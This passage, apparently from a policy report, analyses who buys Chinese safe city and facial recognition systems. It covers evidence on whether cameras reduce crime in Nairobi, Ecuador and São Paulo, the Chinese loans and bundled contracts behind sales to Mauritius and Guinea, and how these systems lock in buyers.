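These results count against the simple explanation that Chinese aid leads governments to adopt surveillance AI, but they do not test whether a loan for a particular system persuades a government to buy that system. Suppose one country has borrowed billions from China for a railway and a dam but has never been offered credit for cameras, while another has borrowed little except a loan that it may spend only on a Chinese safe city system. The first country scores high in the aid test and the second scores low,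 although only the second had a financial reason to choose the Chinese system. Such a loan can cover most of a project's cost. In 2018 the Philippine government agreed to a 12,000-camera system, and a Chinese state bank was to lend 19.11 of the 20.31 billion pesos, according to *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020).

The outcome variable also records only whether a country bought any Chinese surveillance AI, so it misses much of what a loan might do. It would not show the effect of a cheap loan that turned a plan for 200 cameras into one for 2,000, or that won a contract that would otherwise have gone to a South Korean firm in a country that already had a Chinese system. A proper test would need a list of individual tenders with every bid and the credit that came with it, and no one has published such a list.

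### Elections, and six new democracies

Beraja and colleagues also studied how political institutions changed in the countries that bought during unrest. They measured election quality with an index covering fairness, media bias, violence and the presence of monitors, and compared 2005–2007 with the years around 2020. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that had bought more from China during high unrest saw a larger decline. An increase of one standard deviation in total purchases was associated with a fall of 0.56 on the index (standard error 0.21).

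Purchases from the United States were associated with a fall of 0.67. That estimate is noisier (standard error 0.36), but it gives no reason to think American products are less harmful to elections. The Chinese result also depends on which deals are counted. When the team kept only smart city deals, the category closest to a police camera network, the decline shrank to 0.21 (standard error 0.24), which is indistinguishable from zero. The team thinks the cameras are a less likely cause than a broader crackdown, in which rulers harassed the opposition, bought weapons and installed surveillance at the same time.

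Of the 21 countries in the study that had bought an above-median amount of AI from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that had bought less. The team warns that the sample is small. With six new democracies among 44 countries, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.19). Two more new democracies in the first group would have erased most of the difference. Even a reliable difference would not show that surveillance kept the other 20 rulers in place, since rulers who expect to survive may be the ones who invest in it.

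### Crime, strategy and the price of a phone network

Greitens, a political scientist, reached a different view of the buyers five years before the revised trade study. Her team searched company, government and press reports in English, French, Spanish and Chinese, and found that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese policing platforms between 2008 and 2019. She counted a city as an adopter only if it had a full safe city system, not if it had merely bought Hikvision cameras.

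Countries were more likely to buy if they had high crime rates or were strategically important to China. Their level of democracy had little to do with it. Greitens points to projects in France and Germany as well as in Uganda, Pakistan, Laos and Saudi Arabia. The Strauss Center's *Surveillance with Chinese Characteristics* (2019), an announcement for a talk about the same research, adds that political instability did not predict adoption either, which conflicts directly with the finding on unrest.

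Her result supports two explanations, that crime makes governments want a system and that Beijing helps sell it to strategically important countries. Both factors were present in the Philippines, where the contract set a target of cutting crime by 15% and the two governments signed it during a state visit by Xi Jinping. But Greitens did not publish her regression results in the report, which refers to a book in progress. Readers therefore cannot judge how strong either link is or how she measured strategic importance. Beraja and colleagues' findings are easier to trust because they published every coefficient, including the inconvenient ones.

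The direct challenge on aid comes from *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025), which covers 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Governments of populous countries, those of countries with low income per head, and those receiving Chinese aid that year all received more from Huawei. Autocracies received no more than democracies once the researchers allowed for these traits, and neither coup attempts nor natural resources made a difference.

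These findings concern a different product from the one in the trade study, so they don't contradict it. Some of the projects are safe city systems, but communications account for 90% of the money. Indonesia is by far the largest recipient, mainly because Huawei gave Indonesia's state-owned phone company a $300 million credit in 2009. The records also come from AidData's database of Chinese development finance, which is unlikely to include projects that buyers paid for from their own budgets. Some link with Chinese aid was therefore likely from the start. Carter and Carter contrast their result with the one on facial recognition, which they accept as a separate trade with its own customers.

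Unver and Ertan (2022), in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, went further and rejected the regime explanation for China altogether. They combined datasets from Stanford University, the Carnegie Endowment and the World Bank to estimate how a country's characteristics change its odds of importing AI from China or the United States. Regime type drove American exports but not Chinese ones, which went to rich and poor countries of every political kind. American exports went to a smaller group of wealthy nations, and military spending and income per head were their strongest predictors. Unver and Ertan also found that more countries import surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China. This is difficult to reconcile with Feldstein's index and the trade study, which both found Chinese suppliers in more countries than American ones.

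On the other points, the two teams' findings are closer than their conclusions. Beraja and colleagues also found that China's deals are split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries, and that American deals cluster in mature democracies. The teams differ over what an even split means. Mature democracies are richer and import twice as many systems, so a seller with no preference should do most of its business there. By that standard, China's even split is a tilt toward autocracies, and America's concentration in democracies is unremarkable. But if you only count customers, China sells to both groups alike and America is selective. The teams may also differ because Unver and Ertan considered income per head, which the trade study left out.

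### A database with ultrasound machines in it

The fifth study, Hung's *AI Export and Digital Silk Road* (2025), reverses the question. It tests whether Southeast Asian countries that had imported AI from China by 2017 took part in more Digital Silk Road projects between 2018 and 2020, and it found no detectable association. Economic freedom, measured by an index of how open a country is to business, predicted participation much better.

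Hung's result is weak evidence that early purchases did not draw countries deeper into China's digital programme. If they had, a rival would have had to arrive before the first contract. The analysis uses only 29 observations, about three years for each of ten countries, and only Cambodia, Indonesia and Laos had any recorded imports. Those eight imports include ultrasound machines, an earthquake monitoring network and a university's cloud computing laboratory. Two are street-camera systems, one in Cambodia and one in the Indonesian city of Bandung.

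The import figures come from a database of 155 projects, worth nearly $4.5 billion, that AidData compiled with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It covers only projects that Chinese official institutions financed between 2000 and 2017. It therefore records no imports by the Philippines, although Huawei had already begun a safe city project in a district of Manila by 2018. Because the database excludes sales made without Chinese official finance, it can't be used to compare them with sales that had it.

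Most of the recipient countries lacked strong data protection laws in 2017. Yet Solomon (2023) reports in *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China's AI exports* that a much larger share of China's AI projects than of its other projects went to countries that had such laws. She suggests this is because governments with more experience of AI both buy more of it and legislate sooner. On this evidence, a privacy law does not keep Chinese systems out, as the case of Mauritius also shows.

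### How the definitions produce the disagreement

The four studies that compare buyers across the world can be set side by side.

| Study | What counts as a purchase | Does autocracy predict buying from China? | Do Chinese money or interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues | Any announced surveillance AI deal, 2008–2021 | Yes, by about 22 points | No link with total aid |
| Greitens | A police platform with a command centre, 2008–2019 | Hardly | Yes, strategic importance |
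| Carter and Carter | A Huawei project in a database of Chinese finance, 2000–2017 | No | Yes, aid |
| Unver and Ertan | AI imports in three datasets | No | – |

Regime type seems to matter more when a study focuses more narrowly on facial recognition, and Chinese money matters more when a dataset contains more financed infrastructure. Both patterns make sense, because any government can use a phone network but a poor one needs credit to build it, while facial recognition is more useful to a ruler who fears mass protest. Greitens does not fit this pattern, since her platforms include facial recognition and she still found no effect of democracy. The most likely reason is that the platforms are also ordinary policing tools, and that a high threshold for adoption excludes the smaller deals on which the trade study partly relies. This is hard to confirm because her results are unpublished.

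Secrecy affects all of these studies. According to Carter and Carter, Huawei's contract in Mauritius required the police and the national telecoms company to cite confidentiality when campaign groups asked about it. If autocracies hide more of their purchases than democracies do, the true tilt is larger than 22 points. If democracies hide more, it is smaller. This is plausible because American pressure on Huawei since 2019 may have made them reluctant to disclose a Chinese supplier. None of the data goes beyond 2021, so the studies don't cover China's revival of the Digital Silk Road in 2023 or any contract since.

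Facial recognition sales probably do tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies, though the size of the tilt is uncertain and poverty may explain part of it. The evidence of a link with unrest is suggestive. General Chinese aid seems to explain little about who buys surveillance AI, but the effect of loans for specific systems has not been measured.

All these studies also treat a country as a single buyer with a single score for democracy. Greitens notes that mayors, provincial governors or heads of public safety departments often make the first decision on a platform. They want less crime, more tourists and more investment, preferably before the next election, and they may know little about cybersecurity or China. She thinks this favours China's closed, ready-made systems over the open ones the United States prefers, because a closed system starts working sooner.

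## What do buyers want, and do the systems deliver it?

American warnings about Chinese surveillance technology concentrate on China's aims, and Jili argued in October 2026 that they often fail because they neglect what the buyers want. Governments, he says, face urban disorder and tight budgets as well as crime and terrorism. They could respond by reforming their police, but that is slower, more expensive and politically harder than ordering a system from Huawei. Jili sees little evidence, however, that the systems have meaningfully reduced crime or terrorism.

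Research on Ecuador supports his view of the buyers. *Cooperation Between Ecuador and China in Security Technologies* draws on interviews with people involved in the country's emergency and camera network, and concludes that Ecuador's own authorities led the design and adapted Chinese equipment to local needs. Ethiopia shows that a government's wish to watch people need not depend on any one supplier. Jili recounts in *The Spread of Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa* that Ethiopia built its phone and internet networks with Chinese loans, acquired spyware from European and Israeli companies, and received surveillance training and technology from the American National Security Agency in exchange for intelligence.

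Officials and suppliers speak openly about most of their aims. São Paulo runs Latin America's largest facial recognition system, Smart Sampa. A digital counter outside the monitoring centre, called the "prisonometer", shows how many people the system has helped to jail. "Today I can no longer imagine Sao Paulo without Smart Sampa," the city's security secretary, Orlando Morando, said in an AFP report in the Taipei Times (2026). In Kenya, Huawei's local chief executive, Dean Yu, said vehicle tracking and stored video gave police "better evidence to present in court", according to IT-Online's *Counting the economic benefit of safe cities* (2016). Safaricom, the phone company that built Kenya's system with Huawei, also claimed a 14% rise in international visitors and a better national image, IT-Online reported.

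Governments do not advertise the aim of controlling opponents, so the evidence for it is indirect. Autocracies and weak democracies buy somewhat more surveillance AI in years of unrest. The New York Times found that Ecuador's police network also sent footage to the intelligence agencies that had pursued a former president's political enemies, according to TechNode's *Briefing* (2019).

### Nairobi after Westgate

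The attack on Nairobi's Westgate mall in 2013 exposed failures in Kenya's security systems, and the government used it to justify more surveillance. It bought a Huawei safe city system for Nairobi and Mombasa with a loan from the Export-Import Bank of China. Jili writes that the government hurried the loan through, sacrificing competition and transparency. Safaricom was to run the system for five years and then hand it over.

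The police needed better communications at least as much as they needed cameras. Their old radios carried only voice and text, and officers could take hours to respond to a call. Huawei supplied more than 7,000 handheld sets that can send video to the command centre, where over a hundred staff use a map showing each emergency call and the nearest patrols. The centre supports more than 9,000 officers and 195 police stations. Huawei says that the average response time fell from 30 minutes to eight. Replacing the radios and the dispatch system could plausibly produce that gain without software that identifies people.

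Huawei's best-known claim is that crime fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015 in the areas its system covered. Official counts for the whole of Nairobi cover a longer period. The counts up to 2018 come from Nation's *Nairobi and Kiambu leading in crime, new report now shows*, and the last two come from The Standard's *Revealed* (2026).

| Year | Reported crimes in Nairobi | Change from 2014 |
|---|---|---|
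| 2014 | 6,732 | – |
| 2015 | 4,382 | −35% |
| 2016 | 4,954 | −26% |
| 2017 | 7,434 | +10% |
| 2018 | 7,128 | +6% |
| 2024 | 9,717 | +44% |
| 2025 | 9,958 | +48% |

Nairobi's fall in reported crime in 2015 was large. Reported crime in Kenya as a whole rose by 4% that year, and police credited the cameras for the capital's improvement, according to Nation's *Kilifi leads in murders while Nairobi has most crimes, police report says*. A buyer looking at these numbers in 2016 could reasonably have been impressed.

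Three other facts weaken Huawei's claim that crime fell by 46%. Crime in Nairobi had already fallen by 24% in 2014, the year installation began, according to The Standard's *The 2014 national crime statistics*. Mombasa received the same system, but reported crimes there rose by 8%, from 2,946 to the 3,194 given in Business Daily's *Police involved in a third of all crimes*. Across the two cities, reported crime therefore fell by 22%, less than half of what Huawei claimed. And by 2017 Nairobi had more reported crime than before the cameras arrived, as CSIS pointed out. Crime may have fallen by 46% on the streets that the cameras covered, but citywide totals cannot show whether it did.

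The later rise doesn't prove that the system failed, either. The table doesn't adjust for population growth, and people may report more crimes when the police answer faster. Without a comparable city that had no cameras, nobody can say what Nairobi's figures would have been had it not installed them. Some of Huawei's other claims are even harder to check. In a presentation that CSIS examined, the company credits an unnamed "XX Safe City" with raising citizen satisfaction from 60.2% to 98.3%.

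Kenya originally bought the system because of terrorism, and its main test came on 15 January 2019, when Al-Shabaab attacked a Nairobi hotel. *Huawei’s surveillance tech in Kenya* (Francois, 2020) reports that the command centre located and dispatched the first responders and retraced the route of the attackers' vehicle, and that the siege ended in under a day. It cites a police officer who says the system made the difference between life and death for many people, but he was still at police college that day and watched the attack on television. The other person who vouches for the system is a Huawei manager. Their claim that it helped is believable, because radios, maps and vehicle tracking help in a siege, but the system did not prevent the attack.

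The same tracking has been used for private purposes. In 2016 a Kenyan newspaper reported that an auctioneer had worked with a senior traffic officer in the command centre to find the cars of people who had defaulted on loans. Huawei says that it builds and maintains the technology, and that the police are responsible for how they use it.

The purchase evidently satisfied the government as a display of action. Jili considers this the purchase's most important function, since it let the government show the public that it was trying to prevent another attack. After Nairobi's crime figures had risen above their previous level, the government planned in its draft budget policy for 2019 to extend the system to Kisumu, Nakuru and Eldoret.

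### What ordinary cameras do to crime

Better evidence comes from studies that compare places with and without cameras. The leading review, *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), covers 40 years of evaluations and finds a modest but statistically significant fall in crime, with the largest and most consistent effects in car parks. It recommends aiming cameras at vehicle and property crime and combining them with other measures. The review covered 76 studies, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*. Cameras reduced crime when staff actively watched them but not when they only recorded. Only six of the 50 studies that checked whether crime had moved elsewhere found that it had.

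An earlier review, from 2009, put the average fall at 16% and found that cameras worked better in Britain than in other countries. Evidence from the developing world is therefore especially valuable, and the best of it comes from three places in Latin America.

Medellín, Colombia, installed 448 cameras at high-crime spots between 2013 and 2015. Reported crime fell by 19% in the areas they covered, and violent crime by 26%, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Video Surveillance Cameras in Medellín*. The city did not hire enough operators to keep up, so the number of cameras per operator rose from 32 to 69. Prosecutors could not use the footage. Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, conclude that the cameras still reduced crime by deterring offenders, since arrests fell too.

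Police in Montevideo, Uruguay, used their cameras more actively, watching 277 stretches of street and calling a patrol when they saw a crime, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*. Munyo and Rossi (2020) found in *Police‐Monitored Cameras and Crime* that crime fell by about 20%, with no sign of displacement.

Ecuador is the best-documented case of a Chinese-built system that helped. Its network, ECU 911, combines emergency calls with police cameras. The Chinese state firm CEIEC built it, Huawei supplied many of the cameras, and a $240 million Chinese loan paid for it, according to AidData's *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911*. For *Police video surveillance and crime*, Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez (2025) obtained the locations and installation dates of 4,730 cameras and the locations of 447,000 property crimes reported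 between 2014 and 2019. They divided the area around each camera into 100-metre squares and compared the change in crime near a camera with the change more than 500 metres away.

Crime fell by 33% in the square that contained the camera. The effect shrank with distance and disappeared at around 300 metres, the limit of the cameras' view. Between 300 and 500 metres away, crime rose, apparently because some offenders moved. After subtracting that rise, the researchers estimate a net fall of about 12%, or 5,800 fewer reported crimes a year. The benefit was greatest in poor, crowded urban areas where policing is hard. Emergency calls about property crime also fell beside the cameras, but only by 9%.

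The true effect may be smaller than estimated. Before installation, the squares that received cameras had about thirteen times as much crime as those 400 to 500 metres away. Unusually high or low crime tends to drift back towards the average even if nobody does anything, and this could account for part of both the fall and the displacement. The estimates fit that pattern, with the biggest falls where crime had been highest and the biggest percentage rise where it had been lowest. The researchers argue that power supplies, existing poles and internet coverage determined the exact site within a high-crime area. That would reduce the problem, but the initial difference was so large that some of the problem probably remains.

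The result still supports buyers who say that cameras can help. Staffing probably contributed to the fall in crime. About two-thirds of ECU 911's more than 1,500 employees work only on surveillance, which is roughly one person for every five cameras before dividing them into shifts. Only a small number of the cameras had facial recognition, so the result is mainly evidence for ordinary cameras that people watch. The network also gave the intelligence agencies access to its footage, so a system that reduces theft can also help a government follow its opponents.

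### Twenty wanted people among a million faces

Facial recognition is meant to pick a wanted stranger out of a crowd, which ordinary cameras cannot do. This is difficult because wanted people are rare. Suppose a city scans 1,000,000 faces a day, of which 20 belong to wanted people. If the system catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 18 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones each day.

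True alerts: 0.9 × 20 = 18

False alerts: 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000

Only 18 of about 1,018 alerts, or 1.8%, are correct. False alerts far outnumber true ones because there are about 50,000 innocent people for every wanted one. For half the alerts to be correct, with the same 18 true ones, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 55,000. If an officer needs two minutes to check each alert, the checks take 34 hours of staff time a day, which is a burden for a police force that bought the system because it had too few officers.

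The same software's alerts are much more accurate at a political rally, because the people the police are looking for make up a much larger share of the crowd. Suppose 5,000 people attend and 200 of them are already on a police watchlist. With the same error rates, and if the cameras get a clear view, the system gives 180 true alerts and about five false ones, so 97% are correct. A system that is bad at finding fugitives on a busy street can therefore be quite reliable at confirming which known activists came to a meeting.

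São Paulo deals with false alerts by having staff check every alert before anyone acts on it. In 2025 the city also raised the minimum similarity score from 90% to 92%. Between 22 May and 22 November 2025, officers stopped 1,334 people, or about seven a day from 40,000 cameras, according to the city government's second transparency report (*Segundo Relatório de Transparência*). They arrested 1,198, released seven on the spot and took another 129 to a police station before releasing them. Of those 129, 36 were cases of mistaken identity and 88 had warrants that were no longer valid. These results look far better than 1.8%, but they count only people whom officers stopped after staff had screened the alerts.

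Mistakes at this stage have serious consequences. An 80-year-old man spent hours under arrest because the system confused him with a rapist. Armed police handcuffed a psychiatric patient during a therapy session over a warrant that had expired. The system had identified the patient correctly, so a perfectly accurate algorithm would not have prevented the mistake. Morando replies that nobody remained in prison by mistake.

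A study by Pantaleão and Nunes, summarised in a law paper in CONPEDI's *Internet* (2025), found that facial recognition had no significant effect on robbery, theft or murder in São Paulo between February 2024 and July 2025. The city government says that robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025. The study also found no increase in arrests, either of people caught in the act or of those with warrants, which is surprising given the arrests the city attributes to the system. Those arrests may have replaced others that police would have made anyway, or they may be too few to show up in the totals of a city of 12 million people.

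Nunes, a critic of facial recognition, told Brazilian legislators in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas* that it creates false suspicion and overloads the police. His finding does not rule out a small benefit, but the burden of proof lies with the sellers, who have no studies of facial recognition comparable to those of ordinary cameras in Medellín, Montevideo and Ecuador.

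### Which aims require identification

A privacy-preserving rival has the best chance with buyers who can meet their aims without identifying people. The table sorts those aims by what the software has to do. Officers watching ordinary video can still recognise someone they know, even if the software does not identify anyone.

| Aim | What the system must supply | Must it identify people? |
|---|---|---|
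| Deter street crime | Visible cameras | No |
| Send patrols sooner | Live video, alarms and radios | No |
| Manage traffic and crowds | Counts | No |
| Recover stolen cars | Number plates | No, but plates lead to owners |
| Provide evidence for trials | Clear footage of the incident | Afterwards, for those involved |
| Respond to a terrorist attack | Live video, radios and vehicle tracking | Usually not |
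| Stop a known terrorist beforehand | Matches of faces or plates | Yes |
| Find fugitives and missing people | Matches of faces | Yes |
| Impress voters, tourists and investors | Visible equipment and results | No |
| Follow opponents | Matches of faces or plates | Yes |

Most of the uses Kenyan officials and suppliers described fall in the rows that do not require faces. In 2016 the police used Nairobi's cameras to collect video evidence, track number plates, watch the areas around crime scenes and monitor congestion, according to Engineering News' *Safe city systems to support smart city development in Africa*. There is separate technical evidence on whether software can raise those alarms accurately without revealing who is on film.

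Police can look for a stolen car without knowing who is driving it, and a number plate system could delete every plate that is not on the list of stolen cars. But if it keeps them all, it becomes a record of where car owners have been, and such a record made the Nairobi auctioneer's scheme possible. Evidence for trials raises a similar problem, because nobody knows in advance which footage a court will need.

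Catching fugitives is a real demand that a system cannot meet without identifying people. São Paulo's 1,198 arrests in those six months included 38 people wanted for murder and 113 for robbery. Nearly half of the fugitives the system has caught owed child support, according to a report by critics that AFP cites. A city could reasonably decide that catching people wanted for murder or robbery justifies scanning everyone's face, but that catching people who owe child support does not.

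A mayor who wants to show visible action through a large arrest count could reach most of that count without a watchlist of faces. São Paulo advertises its arrests on a public counter, and by March 2026 its programme had caught nearly 4,000 people in the act of committing a crime, compared with 3,000 fugitives. Catching someone in the act does not require a watchlist. The programme's software also raises alerts for intrusion, vandalism and theft, and reads the plates of stolen vehicles, according to ABCD Jornal's *Smart Sampa alcança a marca de 1.000 foragidos da Justiça capturados*.

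## How do loans and bundled contracts shape a purchase?

A government that buys a safe city system on credit may never see a competing offer. Typically the supplier proposes the project, a Chinese state bank lends the money on condition that the buyer spends it on Chinese goods, and the supplier gets the contract without an open tender. A city that could meet its goals without identifying anyone might never learn that another design existed. Mauritius is the best-documented case because its auditors and members of parliament kept asking about the contracts. Guinea's deal, signed in March 2026, is among the newest.

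### From a camera upgrade to a national system

The Mauritian police had been thinking about upgrading their cameras when Huawei sent the government an unsolicited bid in 2015. In *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project*, Kasenally uses public records and interviews with insiders to reconstruct what followed. Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned phone company, joined the early discussions and a delegation to China. The upgrade grew into a plan for 4,000 smart cameras, a command centre, emergency response software and a police radio network. The public first heard of the plan in the 2016–17 budget, which described a pilot.

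Huawei had therefore influenced what the government wanted before other suppliers could make an offer, and they never got the chance to make one. Mauritian procurement law lets the prime minister exempt purchases for national security, and the government used this exemption to choose Mauritius Telecom. On 19 December 2017 the police signed two 20-year leases with the company, one for the cameras and command centre and one for the radios. Huawei signed its own contract to build the system the same month.

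The loan came last, in April 2018, when the Export-Import Bank of China (Exim Bank) agreed to lend Mauritius Telecom $73.7 million at 2% interest over 20 years, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project*. Repayments of principal begin after a seven-year grace period. The government guaranteed the loan, so taxpayers are liable if the company does not pay. This kind of credit is normally a tied loan, which the borrower must spend on goods or services from the lender's country. The Mauritian agreement is confidential, but Kasenally thinks a requirement to use Chinese firms would fit the bank's usual practice.

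Huawei had its contract about four months before the loan agreement, so the bank did not choose the supplier. The prospect of cheap credit may still have helped Huawei win, because a supplier that expects a state bank to finance the deal can promise easy terms from the first meeting.

Guinea's deal began with a framework agreement, which sets out a project's purpose, rough cost and source of money before the parties settle the loan. Imedias' *Guinea Safe City* describes a €50 million agreement, with Chinese financing and Huawei as the builder. It covered cameras with facial recognition and behaviour analysis, a command centre, and traffic control for the capital, Conakry. On 13 March 2026, Guinea's transitional council signed an agreement for $56 million, ADF Magazine reports. The money is an Exim Bank loan for 324 sites in eight cities, according to Shinn. The sums are close enough that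 the two agreements probably cover the same project at different stages. If so, Guinea had chosen Huawei before it signed for the loan, and a rival would have had to compete before the framework agreement.

### The bill for Mauritius

Mauritius launched its command centre in August 2019, two months after the whole project was due to be finished. By January 2021 smart cameras had been installed, though were not necessarily working, at only 756 of 2,000 video surveillance sites, and only one of seven smaller command centres was ready. AidData attributes the delays to a late switch to steel poles, trouble with the servers, camera serial numbers that did not match the specifications, and communications equipment that had gone out of production, or reached "End of Supply".

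The fees run much longer than the construction. For the cameras and command centre, the government agreed to pay $13 million in advance, $16.6 million a year for seven years and $21.6 million a year for the next 13, a total of $410 million. The radios cost another $46 million over the same 20 years, and steel poles add $9.3 million, all before tax. The usual figure of about $455 million for the Mauritian system is therefore a commitment that runs into the late 2030s. The Institute of Development Studies counts $456 million as spending, a figure that equals the camera and radio leases without the poles.

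The schedule also suggests that the leases pass the company's debt on to the taxpayer. The annual camera fee rises by $5 million after seven years, the same length as the loan's grace period, and repaying $73.7 million over the remaining 13 years takes a little under $6 million a year. The purpose of the other fees is less clear. In the first seven years the government owes $129 million on the camera lease alone, far more than the entire loan. Some of this must cover maintenance, staff and equipment that the loan did not finance, but outsiders cannot check whether the price is fair.

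The police refused to give the leases to the national audit office, citing confidentiality clauses, and showed its staff only extracts. The auditors questioned whether such clauses were constitutional, since the constitution gives them access to all public accounts. They also found 760 million rupees of spending, about $25 million by Kasenally's conversion, with no payment vouchers or supporting documents. Kasenally's informants suspect corruption, but the missing documents do not prove it. The public learned the annual fees from the auditors' findings, which appeared in L'Express' *Rapport de l'Audit* (2021), more than three years after the police signed the leases.

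### How much of a loan is a gift

A loan below the rate at which a government could otherwise borrow is partly a gift. The grant element is the size of that gift as a share of the loan. Let *i* be the interest rate on the loan, *r* the rate the buyer would pay elsewhere, and *V* the present value, discounted at *r*, of the principal repayments on each dollar borrowed. With interest paid yearly on the outstanding balance, the grant element is:

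*g* = (1 − *i*/*r*) × (1 − *V*)

The gift disappears if the loan's interest rate, *i*, equals the buyer's usual rate, *r*. It grows with the delay before repayment, because a dollar due in *n* years is worth only 1/(1 + *r*)ⁿ dollars now.

A buyer might borrow at 2% and repay the loan in 15 equal parts, in years 6 to 20. Egypt borrowed on essentially these terms for a railway in May 2026, according to Arab Finance's *El-Sisi approves $200M China Eximbank loan for railway project* (2026). Each $100 borrowed on the example terms works out as follows.

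| Present value per $100 borrowed | If the buyer could otherwise borrow at 5% | If at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Principal repayments | $54.2 | $31.5 |
| Interest payments | $18.3 | $13.7 |
| Total cost to the buyer | $72.5 | $45.2 |
| Gift | $27.5 | $54.8 |

The same loan is worth about twice as much to a government whose credit is so poor that it would otherwise borrow at 10% as to one that could borrow at 5%. If Guinea borrowed its $56 million on these terms, a rival offering an equally good system without a loan would have to cut its price to about $41 million to match the deal if Guinea could otherwise borrow at 5%, and to about $25 million at 10%. Few suppliers have margins that allow a cut of more than half. Guinea's actual terms are unpublished, but other Chinese loans give some idea of the range.

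| Loan | Lender | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius, safe city, 2018 | Exim Bank | $73.7 million | 2%, 20 years, 7 years' grace |
| Guinea, national fibre network | Exim Bank | $214 million | 2%, 20 years, 9 years' grace |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Abidjan cameras, 2016 | Exim Bank | $57.1 million | Unknown |
| Equatorial Guinea, cameras, 2019 | China Construction Bank | $70.3 million | 15 years, first repayment after 2½ |
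| Egypt, railway, 2026 | Exim Bank | $200 million | 2%, 20 years, 5 years' grace, repaid in yuan |

The entry for Guinea comes from AidData's *China Eximbank provides $214 million preferential buyer’s credit for Fiber Optic Cable*, the one for Equatorial Guinea from its *China Construction Bank provides $70.3 million loan for Video Surveillance Project*, and the one for Côte d'Ivoire from its *China Eximbank provides $57.1 million preferential buyer’s credit for Phase 1*. Equatorial Guinea's lender is a state-owned commercial bank, and the borrower there has to start repaying much sooner than the borrowers in the other two countries.

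AidData calculates a grant element of 56% for the Mauritian loan, which corresponds to an alternative borrowing rate of about 10%. Mauritius could probably have borrowed at a lower rate, because it had other willing lenders, including India, which financed its light railway. At an alternative rate of 5%, the grant element is 28%, or about $21 million.

That is a small part of the total cost. Discounted at 5%, the government's 20 years of lease payments come to roughly $290 million, so the system would have cost about 7% more without the subsidy. Even at a 10% discount rate, a rival would have had to undercut Huawei's unsubsidised price by only about 17% over the life of the contract to match the subsidised offer. A rival could more plausibly find savings of that size than the 55% in the table, but they would help it win only if the government compared lifetime costs, which Mauritius didn't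 do.

### Where the calculation misleads

An inflated price can cancel the benefit of a loan. If the buyer could otherwise borrow at 5%, a 38% mark-up cancels the benefit of the illustrative loan, and at 10% it takes a 121% mark-up. A direct award produces no competing bids, so the buyer can't easily tell how large the mark-up is. Zambia's first contract with ZTE did have competing bids, which allowed a complainant to argue that other bidders had been cheaper.

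The calculation can also understate the loan's appeal because it relies on the rate at which the buyer could borrow elsewhere, and some governments have no other lender. A 30% discount does not help a ministry that cannot pay the remaining 70%. Politicians may also care more about this year's budget than about a bill due in year 15. On a $56 million loan at 2%, the government pays only $1.1 million a year in interest until the grace period ends, when different politicians may be in office.

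Egypt must repay the loan in yuan, so it bears the risk that the yuan rises against the Egyptian pound. The right benchmark for the loan's subsidy is the rate Egypt would pay to borrow yuan elsewhere. If that rate is lower than its dollar rate, comparing the loan with dollar borrowing overstates the subsidy.

A tied loan may also use up credit that the government wanted for something else. Guinea and China signed a framework for $20 billion of infrastructure over 20 years, backed by future revenue and used for roads among other things, according to Financial Afrik. There is no evidence that the cameras draw on this framework. But where China limits its total lending to a country, a cheap loan for cameras leaves less credit for roads, so the subsidy is a reason to prefer cameras only if the bank would not have lent the money for anything else.

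### What makes a system hard to replace

The loan affects the first purchase. Once a system is installed, changing supplier costs more, and this lock-in affects later purchases. Thibaut argues that Chinese firms create lock-in by selling a "stack" of connected products, in which buying one layer gives the customer a reason to buy the next from the same supplier. She does not estimate the cost of switching, which probably differs a good deal between layers.

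The network often comes before the cameras. Huawei built Guinea's fibre network with Exim Bank credit, and by 2021 it had built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. In Abidjan, however, the camera project itself included 270 kilometres of fibre. A supplier that already runs a national network knows the country's engineers and ministries and can connect cameras with less work. But fibre can carry video from any manufacturer's camera, so the network mostly gives the incumbent a head start.

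Moving stored data is harder. Mauritius Telecom's *About Safe City* advertises "all-cloud data centres". A new supplier would have to copy the footage and records out of them, or leave the old centres running until the police no longer needed the data. The government would also have to establish who holds the data. Police officers testified in court that Mauritius Telecom had it, but the company said it was in a government data centre.

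The applications tie a buyer to its supplier more than any other part of the package. A new supplier must rebuild the watchlist, because face templates made by one algorithm do not work with another, and must reconnect the alerts, maps, plate records and radios that the old command centre linked. Replacing this software also means changing how the police work. Cameras are fairly easy to replace, since many packages already mix manufacturers.

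Staff skills tie a buyer to its supplier. Officers who have learned one firm's system lose time on another's, and a country whose engineers never learned to maintain the equipment needs the supplier to keep it running. According to Thibaut, Tanzania's Chinese-financed broadband network left the country with this second problem, with local firms confined to low-value work and gaps in domestic management.

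Technical standards take the longest to affect purchases. China has signed 108 standards agreements with 65 national, regional and international partners, and some of its financing for large projects such as railways requires Chinese standards. If a ministry bases its next tender on its existing system's specifications, a foreign bidder whose product doesn't meet them must adapt it or stay out. Chinese companies also help write international standards, which can make equipment easier to combine, so their presence on a standards committee is not in itself evidence of lock-in.

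Mauritius is bound more firmly by its leases than by any of these layers. It owes fees for 20 years and loan repayments until 2038, when the 2019 cameras will almost certainly no longer be in use. If a better system appeared in 2027, it would have to be worth its own price plus the cost of either ending the old contracts or continuing to pay for them.

In Côte d'Ivoire, a first contract led to more. The Exim Bank lent $57.1 million for Huawei's 1,000 cameras in Abidjan, and the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, then financed the second and third phases. The government may have been locked in, or it may have liked the first phase, but either way a rival is at a disadvantage.

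### Training, friendship and votes

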